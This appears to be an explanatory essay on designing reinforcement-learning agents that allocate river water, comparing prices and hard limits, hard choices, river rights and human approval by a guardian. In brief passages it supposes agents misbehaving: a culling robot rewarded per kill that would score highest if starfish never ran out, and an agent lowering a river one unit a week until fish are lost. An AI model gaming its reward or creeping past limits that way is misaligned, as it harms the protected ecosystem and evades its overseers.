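Some training methods find the shadow price automatically. The program starts with a price of zero, raises it when the agent breaks the limit and lowers it when there is water to spare. If it adds 0.05 to the price for each missing unit, the price at the dam goes from 0 to 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375 on its way to 5, and the river gets 0, 25, 37.5 and 43.75 units at those prices. The first two rounds would kill the fish, so the agent has to be trained in a simulation.

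Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared this method with fixed penalties on a classification task where an average had to reach 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties, and none hit the target. When they used the same 20 numbers to set how fast the penalty adjusts, 15 did. They accept that a finer search might find a fixed penalty that works. They also argue that explicit limits improve accountability. Anyone can see that a minimum flow has dropped from 50 to 45, while lowering a penalty can pass for routine tuning.

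Sometimes no price can reproduce a limit. Suppose irrigation were worth 0.05x², because a large canal pays off only when it is nearly full. The agent would give the farms all the water at any price below 5 and none at any price above 5. No price would reliably leave 50 for each. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for a curve of similar shape. The price on deadwood in the simulated spruce forest caused the same kind of jump.

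### When the numbers are wrong

A price and a limit designed to have the same effect can produce very different results when conditions change. Pizer's *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* explains that a price on pollution fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount of pollution uncertain, while a limit does the reverse.

Suppose the designer has to choose between a price of 4 and a minimum of 40 before the season starts. Each unit will turn out to be worth either 2 more or 2 less to the crops than expected, with equal chances. The minimum holds the river at 40 either way. With the price, the river gets 20 if water is valuable to the farms and 60 if it isn't. Weitzman's formula for how much better the price does on average is

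advantage of the price = s² × (c − b) / (2c²)

Here s², the variance of the error, is 4. Each further unit of water for the river costs the farms c more than the one before, where c is 0.1, and benefits the river b less. If every unit in the river is worth the same, b is zero and the price does better than the limit by 20, because the farms take more water when they need it most. If b is 0.3, the limit does better by 40.

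The price looks worse once the fish are counted, because it carries a 50% chance that the river gets only 20 units and the fish die. If the fish are worth more than 40, that risk outweighs the price's average advantage of 20. Weitzman's example of a sharp change in benefits is the pollution level at which a river becomes unfit for swimming.

Dry weather strengthens the case for a limit, because it makes water more valuable to crops and fish at the same time. Weitzman found that a price does worse when costs and benefits rise together, since it lets the farms take more water when the fish need it most. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, also favours limits if there are no reliable probabilities for how steeply costs rise.

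A price works better than a limit when many independent farms share the water. With a single price, each farm can decide how much it needs. An official dividing a fixed amount may give too much to a farm that can barely use it. Letting farms trade their shares would solve much of this problem while keeping the limit.

### Forty units

In a drought only 40 units arrive, so no split can meet the river's minimum of 50. A program that adjusts its price will keep raising it, because the river is still 10 units short even when the farms get no water. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a penalty that never stops growing often means the limit can't be met. The agent could treat the rising price as a signal to call the river's guardian.

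The agent with a fixed price of 4 gives no such signal. Even when the farms have all 40 units, another would be worth 6 to them, so it leaves the river dry. These are some of the choices:

| River | Farms | Crop value | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | Survive |
| 30 | 10 | 95 | Survive |
| 20 | 20 | 180 | Die out |
| 0 | 40 | 320 | Die out |

The even split is hard to defend, even though it looks fair, because the fish die and the farms still lose 140. The realistic choice is between the second row and the last, and keeping the fish alive means the farms lose 225.

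Suppose three reasonable people value the fish at 150, 250 and 400. In a normal year, keeping 30 units in the river costs the farms only 45, so all three would do it. In the drought, the first would give up the fish and the other two would save them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) suggests building an agent with several reward functions, each a defensible way to weigh its goals. The agent acts alone when they all give the same answer and treats the choice as hard when they don't. Wang explores the idea in theory and has not tested it.

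Wang argues that ordinary designs can't detect a hard choice. A single weighted score always produces either a winner or an exact tie. Another common method lists every option that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another. At the dam, if more water is always better for the river, that list contains every possible way to split the water.

A hard choice is also different from a tie. If the options were exactly equal, a slightly better harvest would decide between them, but here raising the farms' loss from 225 to 235 changes nobody's mind. Better fish surveys might not help either, because people can agree on what will happen and still disagree about how much it matters.

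The philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, also wants machines to recognise hard choices and bring in a human. She thinks the options themselves never justify settling such a choice by tossing a coin. Wang thinks an arbitrary pick is fine for minor choices, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but often seems unfitting for grave ones. Both views support giving the drought decision to a person. Wang warns that handing every hard choice to a human would defeat the purpose of agents that must act quickly, such as self-driving cars, but a drought usually leaves time to consult someone.

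Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, separates the question of what to do from what she calls the tragic question, whether any option is free of serious wrongdoing. Asking the tragic question is useful even when it doesn't change the decision, because it makes people think about how to avoid such choices. At the dam, 20 units saved from an earlier wet year would let the farms have 30 units and the river 30, but an agent that plans one season at a time has no reason to save them.

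### What a number leaves out of a right

The minimum of 50 would cover only part of a river's legal rights. The agent would know when to stop taking water, but the number doesn't determine who may complain if it takes too much, or what the river is owed afterwards. If an official lowers the minimum to 30 during the drought, the agent's records will show full compliance, but a guardian could still argue that someone had wronged the river and should repair the damage.

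A seasonal total also leaves out how clean the water is and when it flows, which matters at the hydropower dam. South African law is broader because the Reserve of water it sets aside for basic human needs and aquatic ecosystems covers quality as well as quantity, according to the country's water department (DWS).

Many philosophers hold that a right can't simply be outweighed by a large enough total benefit to others. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, thinks it may be hard to guarantee that an agent guided mainly by optimisation will respect rights. He thinks limits are perhaps the most promising approach, but they have to be fully specified in advance, and agents tend to respect them only approximately. A penalty for going below the minimum, like the one on old forest in the Swedish plan, would still let the agent sell the river's water to anyone who offered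 enough.

### A small risk every year

Inflows are uncertain, so an agent can follow a sensible plan and still break a limit. Suppose that in 2% of seasons only 75 units arrive, and the farms take their 50 before anyone knows the inflow is low. The river gets 25 and the fish die. The river's average flow is still 49.5 units, so a limit on the average would give little protection. A rule that allowed a 5% chance of a breach each season would also permit the plan, even though the chance of losing the fish within 50 seasons is about 64%.

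If the farms took 45 units instead, the river would have 30 even in the dry seasons. This would cost the farms about 26 a season, a modest amount for avoiding a permanent loss. One way to achieve this is to require a minimum average flow across the worst 5% of seasons. That average is 40 under the original plan, and raising it to 45 would require the farms to take exactly 45 units. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows how to train agents under limits of this kind and under limits on the chance of a breach.

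A designer could try to rule out the risk. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes an earlier method that imposes an infinite penalty once the agent has broken a limit. At the dam, if nobody could rule out a season with only 30 units, such an agent would never give the farms any water. People therefore have to set an acceptable level of risk, and it should cover the whole period that matters rather than a single season.

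### Two wetlands and a starfish

Suppose the river's 50 units could go to either of two wetlands, with each unit priced at 4.1 in the first and 4 in the second. As at Lake Malawi, fixed prices favour an all-or-nothing plan, so the agent sends everything to the first wetland and the second dries out. A minimum of 20 units for each would prevent this and leave 10 for the agent to allocate by price.

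If each wetland needs 30, the limits conflict, and the wetlands' equal legal rights give no basis for ranking them. A guardian could ask which wetland would recover sooner and whether its species live anywhere else. If letting a wetland die is a wrong, Nussbaum's question applies here too. A single guardian for both wetlands would have to choose between them, so each may need its own advocate.

Both wetlands might survive if the agent flooded them in turn. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, studied a similar task, where an agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two sites and as much of the rest as possible at another site. No fixed weighting of the three sites can reliably teach this, because at best the right behaviour scores the same as staying at one site forever. Their method keeps adjusting the weights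 while the agent works, so that a neglected site becomes more valuable until the agent returns.

Their method provably meets the limits on average over the long run, provided that some plan can meet them all with room to spare. But a wetland that gets no water for five years and plenty for the next five may meet its limit on average and still lose all its fish, so the designer also needs to limit how long any dry spell can last.

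Protecting a habitat can also mean killing animals. Crown-of-thorns starfish eat coral, and the managers of Australia's Great Barrier Reef consider them a significant cause of the reef's recent decline. COTSbot is a robotic submarine built to find the starfish and inject them with poison. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) reports that it carries 200 lethal doses.

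Chapman et al. and Stellinga et al. both treat the starfish as foreign to the reef, but it is native and does most of its damage during population outbreaks. A robot told to kill invaders would therefore be following the wrong rule. Its rule should depend on how many starfish the coral can support. The same test is useful for invasive animals, since a small number of them may do little harm.

A limit on killing would forbid a cull that a limit on coral loss might require. A price on each starfish's death would at least make the agent look for the smallest cull that works. The price should be higher if the animals can suffer, which is much less certain for starfish than for deer or rats. The reward should depend on the coral's condition, because a robot rewarded for each kill would score highest if the reef never ran out of starfish.

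How often the cull must happen also matters. Killing 1,000 rats once to clear an island is easier to justify than killing 1,000 every year as more arrive. A person should approve the plan and its end date.

### Water for food

So far, the agent has valued irrigation by what the crops sell for. Suppose some of the farmers are poor and need 15 units of water to grow their own food. Their maize is worth 3 per unit of water at market prices, while the larger farms would lose at least 5 for each unit they gave up. An agent that must leave at least 50 units for the river would therefore give all the irrigation water to the larger farms. The poor farmers would get none because their need, like that of the fish, counts for little in the score.

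A second minimum, of 15 units for food, protects the poor farmers in a normal year. The larger farms then get 35 units instead of 50, which lowers their crop value by about 86. The poor farmers' maize is worth 45, so total crop value falls by about 41. That seems a small loss for preventing hunger.

South Africa's *National Water Act, 1998* sets priorities like these, with sustainability and equity as its guiding principles. But the human part of the Reserve covers water for drinking, preparing food and hygiene, not for growing crops, so a farmer who depends on irrigated maize would need some other protection.

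In the drought, the fish need 30 units of water and the poor farmers need 15, but only 40 are available. A designer could rank the goals, so that the agent satisfies one before it considers the next. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers goals ranked this way, such as keeping a driver's tolls within a budget and then finding the most pleasant route. If food ranks first, the river gets 25 units and the fish die. If the fish rank first, the farmers get 10 units and lose a third of their food.

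Replacing the farmers' missing maize would cost about 15, but a lost population of fish that lives nowhere else can't be replaced. The best plan is therefore to keep the river at 30 and get maize to the farmers, as long as it arrives on time. If the delivery is only a promise, food should rank first, because poor people shouldn't have to bear the risk that the promise is broken.

### Combining a floor, a price and human approval

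A price and a limit can work together. Suppose the dam has a minimum of 35, slightly above what the fish need, and the agent earns 4 for every unit it leaves in the river. It must ask the guardian before it goes below the minimum. The river then gets:

| Situation | Price of 4 alone | Minimum of 50 alone | Minimum of 35 and price of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal season | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Crop values double | 20 | 50 | 35 |
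| Crop values halve | 80 | 50 | 80 |
| Designer enters a price of 2 | 20 | – | 35 |
| Only 40 units arrive | 0 | Can't be met | 35, unless the guardian agrees to less |

The combination keeps the fish alive in every row unless the guardian decides otherwise. It also leaves the river 80 units when crops are worth little, whereas the agent with only a minimum still takes everything above 50. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that rules against harm can leave an AI system merely "not-unsafe", with nothing to draw it towards a good result.

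An economist might reply that the minimum is unnecessary if the agent's reward reflects what the fish are worth. Suppose the agent gets 200 if the fish survive and nothing for leaving more water than they need. It would save them in a normal season, when that costs 45, and when crop values double and it costs 90, but not in the drought, when it costs 225. This objective is much better than a flat price per unit. But if the fish were valued at 230, the agent would save them in the drought too, and few estimates are precise enough to distinguish 200 from 230. The agent would also hold the river at exactly 30 in a normal season, with no margin for error.

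Economists can also object that limits waste money when their shadow prices differ between rivers. If the shadow price is 5 on one river and 1 on another, moving a unit of the requirement from the first to the second saves 4. This is a good reason for officials to compare shadow prices when they set limits, but it doesn't justify taking water from a river that is close to losing its fish, because extra flow elsewhere won't replace them.

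Someone who believes the river has rights might object that the price puts all the water above the minimum up for sale. That is true, and the river loses half its water when crop values recover. The minimum should therefore cover everything the right protects, including seasonal floods and access for people with ties to the river, and not just what the river needs to survive. A higher minimum costs the farms more, but the price then applies only to water that people can reasonably trade.

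The approval step could also reduce a prohibition to a formality if the guardian isn't independent of the irrigation company. Some acts, such as draining the river to sell more water, should therefore stay forbidden even if the guardian approves them.

A series of reversible steps can also cause irreversible harm. An agent could lower the river by one unit a week, and each step would look easy to undo until the fish were gone. The agent should therefore ask for approval when its forecast shows the river getting close to 30, not only when it is about to open a particular gate.

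Chapman and colleagues warn that whoever defines an agent's rewards and permitted actions holds power over the outcome, even if officials make the final decision. If the dam's software lets the guardian choose only between fish and crops, the guardian can't use it to choose a grain delivery or a repair to a leaking canal. The guardian needs the right to add options as well as reject them.
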